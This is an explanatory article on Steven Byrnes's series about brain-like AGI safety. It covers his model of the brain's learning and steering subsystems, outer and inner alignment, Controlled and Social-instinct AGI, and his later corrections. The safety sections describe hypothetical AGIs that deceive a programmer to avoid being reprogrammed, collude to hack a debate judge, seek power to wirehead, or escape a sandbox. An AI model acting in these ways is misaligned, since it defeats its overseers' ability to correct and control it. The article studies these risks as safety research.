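# Steven Byrnes's "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety": the 2022 series and its revisions

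## How the 2022 series models the brain

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* is a series of fifteen blog posts by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. It is about how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done as adults and human societies can, for example by inventing technology, running a company, or finding another way when a plan fails. He published the series on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, at roughly a post a week from 26 January to 17 May 2022.

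Byrnes describes himself as a physicist by training. He has a doctorate from Berkeley and worked in physics at universities and in industry before turning to AI safety, according to the biography for his Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation that funded the later revisions of the series.

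The first post gives definitions and motivation. Posts 2 to 7 set out a theory of the brain, and posts 8 to 15 apply it to AGI safety, ending with open problems and advice for people who want to work on them. Byrnes assumes no prior knowledge. He rewrites the posts in place. The current text of posts 2, 3 and 4 dates from January 2026, that of posts 5 and 7 from July 2024, and that of post 6 from June 2026. Each of these six posts has a changelog below it that lists the main differences from 2022.

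### What counts as brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI, which nobody has built yet, is any AGI that shares the main learning and decision principles of the human brain, whether researchers learn those principles from studying brains or reinvent them independently. The term excludes whole brain emulation, which would copy one particular brain neuron by neuron. It also excludes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, which are first trained to predict text.

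The definition of brain-like AGI doesn't require human motives. An AGI could learn and plan as people do and still want things no person has ever wanted. In the third post, *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes calls this the default outcome, and he cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not depend on the usual social feelings. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary to get learning started. Whether an AGI has the others depends on what its programmers put in.

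Byrnes thinks such an AGI could come within decades, partly because a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. Many engineers can train a neural network to recognise images, but nobody can explain step by step how the trained network uses its millions of parameters to recognise a fish. Researchers would need to understand only the brain's learning algorithm, and perhaps not all of it, since people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum. He declines to give a date and thinks both five years and a hundred years are possible.

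### Learning from scratch

The theory begins with a claim about where in the brain learning happens. The second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), defines a part of the brain as "learning from scratch" if its outputs at first help the organism no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime.

Byrnes offers two comparisons, a neural network with random initial weights and an empty memory store. The network's architecture may be elaborate and may make some patterns easier to learn than others, but its outputs start as noise and improve only with training. The memory store could be a new flash drive or, in the brain, the hippocampus. The ability to recall memories is valuable, but at birth there are no memories to recall. Byrnes proposes that the whole cortex is a memory system in this broad sense, which starts out empty but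 is sophisticated enough to find patterns within patterns and query itself.

Byrnes distinguishes learning from scratch from the "blank slate" view of human nature, because he holds that much of what a learning algorithm needs is innate. This includes the rules for changing connections, the rules for computing an output from what has already been learned, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning. The cortex would still count as learning from scratch if it ran fifty thousand different algorithms in fifty thousand patches. Learning also doesn't always mean learning from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error, and a naturalist would rightly call the resulting song innate.

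Plasticity is a still broader notion, meaning only that something in the brain changes durably under certain conditions. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens each time the animal wins a fight, which makes the animal more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program. A learning algorithm may adjust millions of parameters and would probably work better with more, but it is hard to say what scaling up a counter would mean.

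Byrnes argues that the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain), the cerebellum, the hippocampus and much of the amygdala learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. In 2022 Byrnes put the share of the brain that learns from scratch at 96 per cent, which he later revised to "more than 90".

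### The evidence for the hypothesis

Byrnes gives four lines of evidence, and he relies most on the least formal of them. For years he has assumed that the hypothesis is true and tried to explain neuroscience and psychology under that restriction. Whenever the cortex does something useful, he has to explain how it learned to do so and from what signal. If the hypothesis were wrong, he would expect to get stuck quickly, and he reports that he has not. This is weak evidence for anyone else, because Byrnes judges his own explanations and the post does not list any cases where he tried and failed.

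Newborn behaviour offers a more direct test. If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start out useless, the brainstem and hypothalamus must be responsible for whatever a newborn does well without learning it. Byrnes cites John Morton and Mark Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that the evidence pointed to control of newborn perception and movement from below the cortex. In the comments under the fourth post, *The “short-term predictor”* (2022), he adds a 1982 experiment in which infant rats still appeared to suckle normally after surgeons removed their cortex. He calls this only suggestive, because the operation left in place other parts of the brain that supposedly learn.

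Such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their own tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Infants may also have learned a behavior before they are tested. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may take place in the womb.

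The third argument for learning from scratch rests on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every region of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Adult cortex handles vision, hearing, language, movement and planning. A single learning algorithm could acquire all of these abilities, just as one type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements depending on its data and training signals. Byrnes sees no other way to reconcile uniformity with the cortex's varied functions. The argument has force only for readers who already accept uniformity, which neuroscientists disagree about.

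The last and most technical argument concerns "pattern separation", which the brain appears to perform in several places. Pattern separation combines a set of input signals in many ways and passes the results on along a much larger number of lines. In machine learning terms, this is a very wide layer with fixed random weights. Some of the combinations will be useful by luck, and a later layer can learn which ones. Tiny neurons called granule cells do this combining, and an adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes argues that their wiring is random at a small scale. If so, nothing fixes in advance what any given output will represent, so no innate circuit further along could use the outputs, and the later layer has to learn.

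One argument for random wiring is that the human genome is too small to hold an individual instruction for every cell. It holds less than a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, which is under a fifth of a bit for each granule cell in the cerebellum. A short genetic rule could still generate a regular pattern, however. The experimental support comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which differ in the wiring of the equivalent cells. Byrnes says he is unsure about vertebrates. The argument is fairly persuasive for the cerebellum but more doubtful for the cortex, and a neuroscientist challenged the cortical claim in the comments. Scholars who believe in innate mental modules, such as Steven Pinker, reject the hypothesis altogether.

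### Two subsystems

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest the Steering Subsystem. He compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines of code in a tax program that attach a certain form when the taxpayer lives in a certain state. The brainstem and hypothalamus contain the biological equivalent, such as rules for which muscles to contract to vomit, when to raise goosebumps, and how to respond to a lack of food. They also steer the Learning Subsystem by sending it training signals. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run similar algorithms, but the human brainstem might reward social success where the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

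Each subsystem has its own sensory equipment. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Byrnes's third post defends this duplication against the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited it as an example of clumsy evolutionary design. Much of the series depends on the post's argument. To a mouse, a dark blob expanding overhead often means a bird of prey, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. The visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark blobs, but which neurons do so depends on the individual mouse's experience, so the genome cannot wire the circuit to them in advance. The trigger therefore needs a detector that does not learn from scratch.

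By the same reasoning, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what a person understands about the world. Debt, popularity and soy sauce are learned concepts, so no innate circuit can refer to them directly.

The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory of the 1960s and 1970s in which a rational new brain sits on top of an emotional one and a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects the theory's evolutionary story because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simpler versions of both subsystems. He also rejects the idea that reason and instinct are opposed. He argues that a hunger striker's wish for food and wish for freedom both ultimately come from innate drives, and that the two subsystems work together like interlocking gears.

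### From short-term to long-term prediction

In Byrnes's model, innate circuits cannot refer to learned concepts, so he builds a connection between the two from a simple component he calls a short-term predictor.

Suppose a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later is hit in the face by a ball. The golfer soon learns to flinch at the shout. In the fourth post, Byrnes explains this with a circuit that has three kinds of connection. Context lines carry any information that might be relevant, an output line triggers the flinch, and a supervisor line carries the innate signal that arrives when the ball hits. The circuit strengthens the links to the output from context lines that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal. This is supervised learning because, after each attempt, the circuit receives the output it should have produced. An innate reflex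 would protect the golfer from the first ball, but it could never use a learned cue such as knowing that one is on a golf course.

A prediction range of a fraction of a second is too short for most purposes, so the fifth post, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2022), extends it by feeding the predictor's output back into its own supervisor line. Byrnes's example is the production of digestive enzymes. Most of the time the Steering Subsystem is in "defer-to-predictor mode", in which it accepts the predictor's output and passes it back as the training signal. It switches to "override mode", in which innate circuitry substitutes its own value, if the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, or has been making enzymes for a long time with no sign of food.

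In symbols, let p(t) be the prediction at time t and s(t) the supervisor signal. Training moves p(t) towards s(t + 0.3). In defer-to-predictor mode s(t) equals p(t), so the error that drives learning is

p(t + 0.3) − p(t).

When nothing relevant changes, the error is zero and the prediction stays the same, even for ten minutes, until an override corrects it. When the situation changes, the newer, better-informed prediction corrects the older one. After enough experience, the upward and downward overrides balance out, and the animal starts making enzymes early enough before a meal.

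This circuit is closely related to temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Textbook versions add the reward to the prediction instead of switching between the two, so the error becomes r(t + 0.3) + p(t + 0.3) − p(t), where r is the reward. The textbook circuit learns to predict the sum of future rewards, while Byrnes's learns to predict the next override, whenever it comes. He thinks the brain is closer to the switching version, because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He says the choice matters little for the larger picture, and that he has worked through the circuit in his head without simulating it.

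### The decision loop

The complete model is a version of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from reward, a number that measures how well things went but does not include what the learner should have done instead. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses what to do, and another (the critic) learns a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to go. A model-based system also learns a model of the world, which it can use to evaluate a plan before trying it.

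In Byrnes's version, the brain learns its world-model mostly by predicting sensory input and correcting the model when a prediction is wrong. For example, a person who opens a closet door and notices at once that somebody has oiled the hinge must have been expecting the old squeak. Prediction alone cannot make decisions, however. A person who predicts that he will sing and then sings is as accurate as if he had predicted that he would dance and then danced, so choosing between them requires a reward.

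Each cycle of the loop begins when the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a memory, an idea, or a plan to go to the gym. Perception and knowledge limit which thoughts are possible, so nobody sitting at a desk in Boston can sincerely think that he is scuba-diving off Madagascar. Next, a bank of long-term predictors called the Thought Assessors takes the cortex's activity as context and estimates which innate reactions the thought will lead to. There may be hundreds of Thought Assessors, including one each for tasting something sweet, goosebumps, and the stress hormone cortisol. The most important one produces the "valence guess", an estimate of how good the thought is overall.

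The Steering Subsystem receives these estimates along with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It then sets the actual valence by accepting or overriding the guess. A thought with high valence persists, brings up related thoughts, and can start to move muscles. A thought with low valence disappears, and the Thought Generator produces another. The signals from the Steering Subsystem then train both the Thought Assessors and the Thought Generator, and the cycle begins again.

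| Part of the model | Approximate location | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Generator | Cortex | Actor and world-model |
| Valence Thought Assessor | Most of the striatum | Critic (value function) |
| Other Thought Assessors | Parts of the striatum and amygdala | None in standard designs |
| Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Reward function, together with innate reflexes |

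The model departs furthest from the textbook in the third row, and an experiment on rats shows why Byrnes includes it. The rats had learned to associate a cue with an unpleasantly salty taste. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the cue became attractive at once, before the rats could discover that salt now tasted good. A single learned value for the cue would still have been negative. On Byrnes's account, a separate assessor predicted the taste of salt, and the Steering Subsystem, which also had a signal of salt shortage, overrode the valence guess.

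A textbook reward scores only what has just happened, while Byrnes's valence also reflects what is about to happen, so the correspondence with reinforcement learning is loose here too. For this reason, he changed the label "Will lead to reward?" in his diagrams to "Valence guess" in July 2024. He has also withdrawn, as mistaken, much of the anatomy he attached to the loop in 2022. In the fifth post, he does not claim decisive proof for what remains, but argues that such circuits would be useful, fit the brain's known wiring, and match everyday experience. For example, people salivate before they eat but cannot salivate at will the way they can wiggle a thumb, as one would expect if innate signals train those responses separately.

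### From a slice of cake to a plan

Byrnes's worked example of how a goal comes about is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. He ate a slice once, enjoyed it, and has wanted another ever since.

Before his first slice, his world-model already contained a great deal about cakes, shops, birthdays and relatives, all learned from experience and without innate labels. When he took a bite, brainstem circuits that respond to sweet, energy-rich food overrode the current valence guess with a high value. This produced an error in the valence Thought Assessor, which strengthened its links to whatever was active in the cortex at that moment, including the pattern for prinsesstårta. Reinforcement learning researchers call this step credit assignment, and it can go wrong because other things were active in the cortex too.

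From then on, the thought of eating prinsesstårta has a positive valence guess even when there is no cake. The Steering Subsystem has no evidence against the guess and defers to it, so the thought lingers. As a birthday approaches, the Thought Generator produces the idea of dropping hints to the family. Hinting is not pleasant in itself, but the world-model connects it with getting the cake, so the thought "hint, and then get prinsesstårta" contains the pattern that the assessor has learned to score highly. This thought has a higher valence than the thought of doing nothing, so Byrnes drops the hint, which he does by writing about the cake in a blog post. As long as the idea of the cake stays in mind, its valence can sustain a plan through many steps that bring no reward of their own.

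### Where the goals form

In this example, the brainstem responded to a taste, and the goal formed around a concept that happened to be active in the world-model at the time. None of the innate circuitry refers to prinsesstårta.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would be in the same position as the genome. Their source code would have what Byrnes's introduction to the series calls a "reward function slot", and they could write whatever they liked in it. Suppose they want the AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. That goal depends on a concept which, if it exists at all, will be a pattern somewhere in an enormous learned structure that no human wrote or labelled. Early in training, the concept will not exist. So the programmers cannot simply write a line of code that attaches a reward to it.

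Natural selection would have favored a desire for many descendants, but the second post points out that the genome has no way to pick out the neurons that will come to represent that idea, and some people never form the idea at all. Instead, the genome supplies innate drives for things like food and company. Some of the goals people build on those drives, such as a life without children, work directly against the evolutionary process that produced them.

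## The safety problem and the research agenda of 2022

Programmers who cannot attach a reward directly to the concept they care about may end up with an AGI that wants something else. In the second half of the series, Byrnes argues that such an AGI would probably be dangerous and considers how to prevent that. The tenth post, *The alignment problem* (2022), explains why technical alignment is hard. Technical alignment means building an AGI with the motivations its designers intended. Some researchers reserve the word "alignment" for particular goals, such as doing what a supervisor wants or sharing the values of humanity. Byrnes uses it more broadly because he considers the right goal an open question. On his definition, an AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell is aligned if its designers intended that.

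### Why a slightly wrong goal is dangerous

Goodhart's law is the observation that when people optimise a measure of what they want, they get what it captures at the expense of everything it leaves out. Byrnes illustrates it with the story of a Soviet shoe factory with limited leather. Officials judged the factory by the number of shoes it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. The same thing happens in AI, where one program learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game. A reward function is a measure of this kind, and a brain-like AGI would pursue whatever its programmers had actually written.

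Byrnes argues that an AGI would be clever enough to understand what its programmers meant, but that understanding a goal does not lead anyone to adopt it. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell people that they created humanity and meant them to eat their own children. Even if the aliens could prove this, people would refuse a gene that would correct the mistake. Programmers could try to make the AGI want to do what they mean, but they would have to express that in code too. If they settled for pressing a button whenever the AGI behaved as they intended, the AGI might come to want the button pressed and torture them until they pressed it.

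The AGI's goal may be wrong because of Goodhart's law, and a wrong goal is likely to be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different final goals to require the same intermediate ones. An AGI with the goal of curing cancer is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal, gains money and influence, and makes copies of itself.

In an example based on the decision loop from Byrnes's model of the brain, the cancer-curing AGI sees its programmer open her laptop. Its Thought Generator produces the idea of letting her reprogram it, but that would make a cure less likely, so the thought gets a low valence and disappears. The next idea, tricking her into leaving the AGI alone, gets a high valence, so it persists and leads to action. The AGI does this without a built-in drive for self-preservation. Byrnes compares its motive to that of a sick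 and exhausted novelist who refuses to die before finishing the book.

The AGI in this example has only one goal. If it also disliked deceiving people, the trick might have a low valence, so the argument depends on how hard it is to install such a dislike reliably. Byrnes names an important exception to instrumental convergence. An AGI that wanted to do whatever its supervisor wanted would let the supervisor shut it down. Such a motivation is "corrigible", and it would give the designers a chance to correct their other mistakes. They would still have to install that motivation, and a small error in it could bring back the dangerous intermediate goals.

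### Two places where motivation can go wrong

Byrnes divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. An AGI is outer-aligned if its reward function gives high rewards when the AGI is doing what its designers intended, and low rewards when it isn't. It is inner-aligned if its learned value function, which scores plans, agrees with the rewards those plans would bring. The terms come from *Risks From Learned Optimization* (2019), which concerns AI built entirely by an automated search resembling evolution. Byrnes instead expects humans to write the learning algorithm and the reward function.

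Byrnes illustrates the difficulty of outer alignment with an imagined 700-page philosophy book on how an AGI should act ethically. Nobody knows how to turn such a book into code that outputs a reward, so researchers look for a substitute they can score. In a proposal called AI safety via debate, two copies of an AGI argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. Byrnes doubts that the copies would keep each other in check, partly because they could cooperate to hack into the judge and both collect the reward.

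Some rewards may also be dangerous in themselves but necessary for learning. An AGI probably needs innate curiosity to become capable, but one curious enough about the digits of pi might wipe out humanity to make room for supercomputers. Byrnes thinks programmers could switch curiosity off once the AGI was intelligent enough, though they might wait too long.

Even a perfect reward function would leave the inner problem unsolved, because many different goals fit the same history of rewards. If programmers give an AGI negative reward whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to dislike lying, or it may learn to dislike getting caught. Both lead to the same behaviour until the AGI thinks of a lie that nobody would detect. The value function has never scored such a thought and can only compare parts of it with older ones. It is therefore least reliable on new ideas, which are the reason people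 want an AGI.

A goal that was right at first can also change in meaning as the AGI learns. An AGI that wants to do what a certain person wants may start with a crude psychology in which people have consistent wishes. Once it learns that the person's wishes contradict each other and vary with the situation, the goal no longer has an obvious meaning. Byrnes notes that this could happen after seven years of scrupulously helpful behaviour, by which time people trust the AGI with a great deal.

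A brain-like AGI keeps learning while it works, so its designers can't simply stop its learning once it has good goals. Its goals can't be good from the start either, because its value function starts out random. But instrumental convergence predicts that an AGI will try to preserve its current goals as a means of achieving them. Early in training, the AGI is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its goals. Later, it will be able to interfere, so safety depends on whether it has become corrigible by then. Byrnes calls this a "terrifying handoff", and he had no reliable way to ensure that the AGI would become corrigible in time.

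Perfect inner alignment would not be desirable either. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high score to a plan for hacking into the Steering Subsystem and setting the reward to infinity. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. An AGI that planned to wirehead would foresee that humans would try to repair it, which would give it a reason to seize power first. Learning that stops short of perfect prediction might prevent this. For example, Byrnes knows from reading that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but he doesn't crave it because he has never taken it.

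Byrnes treats the division into inner and outer alignment as a starting point. He judges a change to the value function by whether it brings the AGI closer to what the designers intended, even if the function then predicts reward less accurately. He also hopes for better methods of finding out what a trained network represents (interpretability), which could let designers compare the AGI's goals directly with their own intentions.

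### How alignment differs from safety

Alignment concerns what an AGI is trying to do, and safety concerns whether it causes a catastrophic accident. In a talk to the AI research group EleutherAI, published as a transcript in March 2023, Byrnes described such accidents as cases where the AI does something that nobody, including its programmers, wanted. This definition excludes a murderer's successful use of an AGI, just as "nuclear weapons safety" excludes the deliberate launch of a missile.

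An aligned AGI could still cause an accident. It might design a fusion power plant for users who hadn't thought to ask whether the design also made nuclear weapons easier to build. Or it might make a mistake while trying in good faith to build an aligned successor. Byrnes was modestly optimistic about such cases, because people could ask the AGI what they had overlooked, and it would sincerely want to help them.

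A misaligned AGI might be harmless inside a sealed box with no internet connection. Byrnes thought engineers could build such a box, but the AGI would be useless unless people read its answers and acted on them, and then it could manipulate those people. An AGI that knew only mathematics might be safe too, but it would not stop another group from building a more capable and dangerous one. He thought limiting an AGI to low-impact actions would work only if the AGI wanted to limit itself, which is again a question of alignment. He concluded that alignment was very nearly necessary and sufficient for the safety of brain-like AGI, and he favoured boxes and tests as extra protection.

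### Controlled AGI

Byrnes proposed two routes to alignment in April 2022. The current versions of the posts about them date from July 2024, and their changelogs record only minor changes.

On the first route, Controlled AGI, the programmers choose a goal and try to install it more or less directly, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects or doing whatever a supervisor asks. They would replace the human brain's Thought Assessors, such as those for sweetness and goosebumps, with assessors of their own choosing. One might estimate whether a plan involves being helpful, and another whether it involves deceiving anyone or tampering with the AGI's own learning. The programmers would combine the scores so that an excellent score on one could not make up for a disastrous score on another. They could also change the weight of each score while the AGI was running, which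 would change its desires at once, much as nausea makes even the thought of cake unpleasant.

The assessors would need training signals. Byrnes suggests showing the AGI YouTube videos that people have labelled, for example wherever one character deceives another. This leads to what he calls the first-person problem. The designers want the AGI to dislike being deceptive itself, but from videos it might learn to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes would want to shut such an AGI down before it escaped human control. The designers could label the AGI's own actions instead, but then it would have to act before they could trust it, and they would again have trouble distinguishing dishonesty from getting caught.

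Even if a goal were installed correctly, the AGI would face situations that its training never covered. To an AGI, "human flourishing" would be a loose collection of learned associations, and no possible future would match all of them. An AGI that searched for the closest match might prevent society from ever changing again, or replace humanity with characters in a video game.

Byrnes was cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when an AGI's concepts were breaking down, but he didn't know what should happen next. The monitor could reject any plan that raised doubts. If this left the AGI unable to act, its programmers would probably make the monitor less strict until the AGI did something useful, which might make it less safe. A better AGI would want to ask people for clarification. But that desire would also depend on a learned concept, which would have its own unclear cases,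 such as a supervisor who is drunk or confused.

### Social-instinct AGI

On the second route, programmers would work out which innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem underlie human compassion and morality, and put similar ones into the AGI. They might weaken some drives, such as jealousy, and strengthen others. They would not know in detail what goals the AGI would develop, but would trust it because they understood the process that produced them.

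Nobody had worked out these circuits in 2022, though Byrnes discussed what they might look like in the thirteenth post. In his EleutherAI talk, he said someone would have to discover how social instincts work and then persuade programmers to include them. An AGI without compassion would be easier to build.

A good upbringing would not make up for missing instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees with affection from birth, and some of these attempts ended in maulings. But the right instincts wouldn't be enough either, because human values also vary with culture and experience. An AGI would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, so its designers could not assume it would turn out as people do. They would need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and no such theory existed. Without one, editing the drives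 would be risky. For all Byrnes knew, the sense of fairness might develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy, so that removing jealousy would also remove the sense of fairness.

Competition could make a careful upbringing harder. If a brain-like AGI ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could go through twenty years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with humans would take far longer, so a team that insisted on them could fall behind teams that skipped them. Byrnes thought an AGI might learn much of what it needed by watching sped-up videos of people.

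Byrnes recommended work on both routes because nobody knew whether either was feasible or which would turn out better. Designers could also combine them, using control methods while debugging a Social-instinct AGI or giving a Controlled AGI some social instincts as a precaution. He was somewhat more hopeful about Social-instinct AGI because kind people exist, while there is no natural example of a Controlled AGI. But kind people are weak evidence about an AGI that differs from every human in its body, upbringing and perhaps intelligence.

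### The seven research programmes

In *Conclusion*, the last post of the series, Byrnes turned these gaps into seven research programmes and rated each out of five according to his enthusiasm for it. The January 2026 version lists eight.

| Programme, May 2022 | Rating | What success would give |
|---|---|---|
| Checking Byrnes's neuroscience | 4 | Grounds for keeping or discarding the theory on which the series rests |
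| Reverse-engineering human social instincts | 5 | The innate drives that programmers need for Social-instinct AGI |
| Building a large open-source world-model that humans can read | 3 | A reference for interpreting the concepts in an AGI's own world-model |
| Building a secure and easy-to-use sandbox | 3 | A place where an AGI with unreliable motives could learn without escaping onto the internet |
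| Extending concepts to edge cases | 5 | At least much of what programmers need for Controlled AGI |
| Proving anything about meaning in a learned world-model | 5 | Complete confidence about what an AGI is trying to do |
| Solving the whole problem | 5 | A full plan for safe AGI, including training data and tests |

Byrnes rated the programme to check his neuroscience below four others, although several of the other programmes depend on it. He wrote that if posts 2 to 7 were wrong, the rest of the series should be discarded too. He knew of no careful, well-researched analysis of their claims, and in 2019 he had still known almost no neuroscience.

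In the programme on social instincts, researchers assume that the theory is right and try to work out what the brain's reward function contains. Byrnes had the impression that neuroscientists had written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none on this question. They could study learning in rats without answering it, because cheese and electric shocks work well enough as rewards and punishments.

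He was less sure about the two programmes that resemble ordinary computer science. The readable world-model could build on Cyc, a database with hundreds of thousands of concepts that humans have labelled. But he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that AGI programmers wouldn't use even an excellent world-model, or that it would help them little more than a mediocre one. He gave the sandbox three stars mostly because he didn't know much about the subject.

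The edge cases in the fifth programme can be ordinary. If someone believes in a false god, it is unclear whether an AGI that talks him out of the belief is being "helpful", because doing so fits some of the word's associations and conflicts with others. Programmers need a principled way for the AGI to refine such concepts, and Byrnes had no good ideas for one.

He thought the sixth programme might be impossible. Proofs about an AGI's motives would have to remain valid as its world-model changed, and cover concepts as vague as honesty in futures transformed by technology the AGI had invented. The last programme is a catch-all for design choices that depend on one another too closely to be divided into separate projects.

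### The takeaways of May 2022

Summing up the finished series, Byrnes wrote that neuroscience already supported concrete claims about brain-like AGI. He described building it as an ongoing project that might well be completed "within the next decade or two", or by about 2032 or 2042.

Byrnes expected that, without a good technical plan, researchers experimenting with these algorithms would probably create out-of-control AGIs by accident, with consequences that could include human extinction. No good plan existed, and no one could assume that one would appear in time, because researchers could build a powerful brain-like AGI without first learning how to control its motives. He thought there was plenty of useful work to start on immediately. He roughly estimated that technical AGI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year at the time, and the only funders he knew of with an explicit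 interest in it were philanthropic foundations.

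## Corrections and research from 2022 to November 2025

After finishing the series, Byrnes made reverse-engineering human social instincts his main research project. He also kept correcting the neuroscience that project depends on.

### A smaller Learning Subsystem

In July 2024, Byrnes corrected his 2022 claim in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that the whole telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain, learns from scratch. He labeled the changelog entry "BIG CHANGE". The neuroscientist Larry Swanson divides the telencephalon into three parts by how they develop in the embryo: the cortex, the striatum and the pallidum. Byrnes still thinks the cortex and striatum learn from scratch, but he now regards parts of the pallidum as basically an extension of a brainstem system that regulates arousal, which puts them in the Steering Subsystem. Whether other parts of the pallidum belong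 there too depends on where one draws the boundary of a learning algorithm.

He also removed the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. He still thinks it helps run the cortex's learning algorithm, but it also does other things, and he did not want to overclaim. Together, the two changes lowered his estimate from 96 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

The safety argument requires only that concepts form in a learned, unlabelled structure, so it does not depend on either figure. In the brain, that structure is mainly the cortex, which the correction did not affect. The change matters more to researchers looking for innate drives, because they now have somewhat more tissue to search.

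In the same revision, Byrnes added an argument for cortical uniformity. Some areas of the cortex have three layers and others six, with gradual transitions between them. He argues that a single learning algorithm with different settings could vary gradually in this way, but two unrelated algorithms could not, since no useful program is halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic problems.

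### Does the cortex get a head start?

The most detailed objections came in 2022 from a neuroscientist who commented on the post under the name Jan. Jan asked why evolution would not have produced a cortex that already responded to edges, since edges have been part of the visual world for as long as animals have had eyes and such a cortex would be useful sooner. Byrnes replied that evolution could not do this if the granule cells' wiring is random at a small scale.

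Jan accepted this for the cerebellum but doubted it for the cortex. Neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer respond to similar things, and they form orderly maps that recur in species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution. Even random local wiring would therefore pass on a fairly predictable signal, which evolution could exploit. Jan added that the connections from this layer to the next are not random. Finally, even in animals that have never seen anything because experimenters sewed their eyelids shut, neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to edges at particular angles.

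Byrnes asked whether that last result would hold without retinal waves, which are bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. Jan answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. This helps Byrnes, because the waves could serve as practice data, and learning in the womb counts as learning within a lifetime. But it also makes his hypothesis harder to test. If a newborn's cortex does something useful, he can attribute the ability to learning before birth, so a decisive experiment would have to control this spontaneous activity too.

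Jan also argued that an animal doesn't have time to learn everything from nothing. Byrnes offered a counterexample, the convolutional network, which is a standard design for recognising images. Its architecture favours small patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture, so it learns much faster, yet its weights start out random. Jan agreed that innate knowledge can be in the architecture or the learning rule, but pointed out that it could then pass into the weights very quickly. In the extreme case, the first step of learning would set every weight to its adult value. That would also undermine the safety argument, because a genome that could write a concept into particular neurons could also attach a drive to them.

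Byrnes and Jan came closest to agreement when Byrnes set biology aside and asked whether computer code that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. Jan thought it might, and also thought that whatever evolution had built into the cortex was probably not strictly necessary. That much agreement is enough for Byrnes's claim that an AGI's goals will be hard to specify, but Social-instinct AGI needs a correct account of where human drives come from.

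In October 2024, Byrnes added a reference to Blumberg and Adolph (2023). They conclude that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that it takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. They also argue that child development researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. The paper supports Byrnes on what newborns do, but Jan's strongest evidence concerned vision, and a cortex could respond to edges in an orderly way long before it controlled a limb.

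### Errors, changed views and new terms

Most of the errors Byrnes acknowledged in this period concern where in the brain something happens. They include the telencephalon claim, the anatomy of the decision loop, which he withdrew, and a paragraph about the medial prefrontal cortex in the thirteenth post, which he deleted because he had come to think it mostly wrong. In June 2025 he also corrected his attribution of the "extended striatum" idea to Swanson, giving most of the credit to Lennart Heimer. The idea groups the striatum with related structures such as part of the amygdala.

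Other edits changed only the vocabulary. Byrnes mostly replaced "neocortex" with "isocortex", partly to distance himself from popular theories of an old and a new brain. He also added the comparison with business logic to the third post.

Byrnes's clearest change of view was about envy, the main example in the thirteenth post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). By July 2024 he doubted that envy was a social instinct. He reasoned that a child who sees another child with a juice box is frustrated because the juice is on his mind and he can't have it. An empty shelf in a shop could produce much the same frustration, but nobody would call that envy. He replaced the example with the desire to be liked and admired, which he was fairly sure was innate.

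### How an innate circuit could detect an insult

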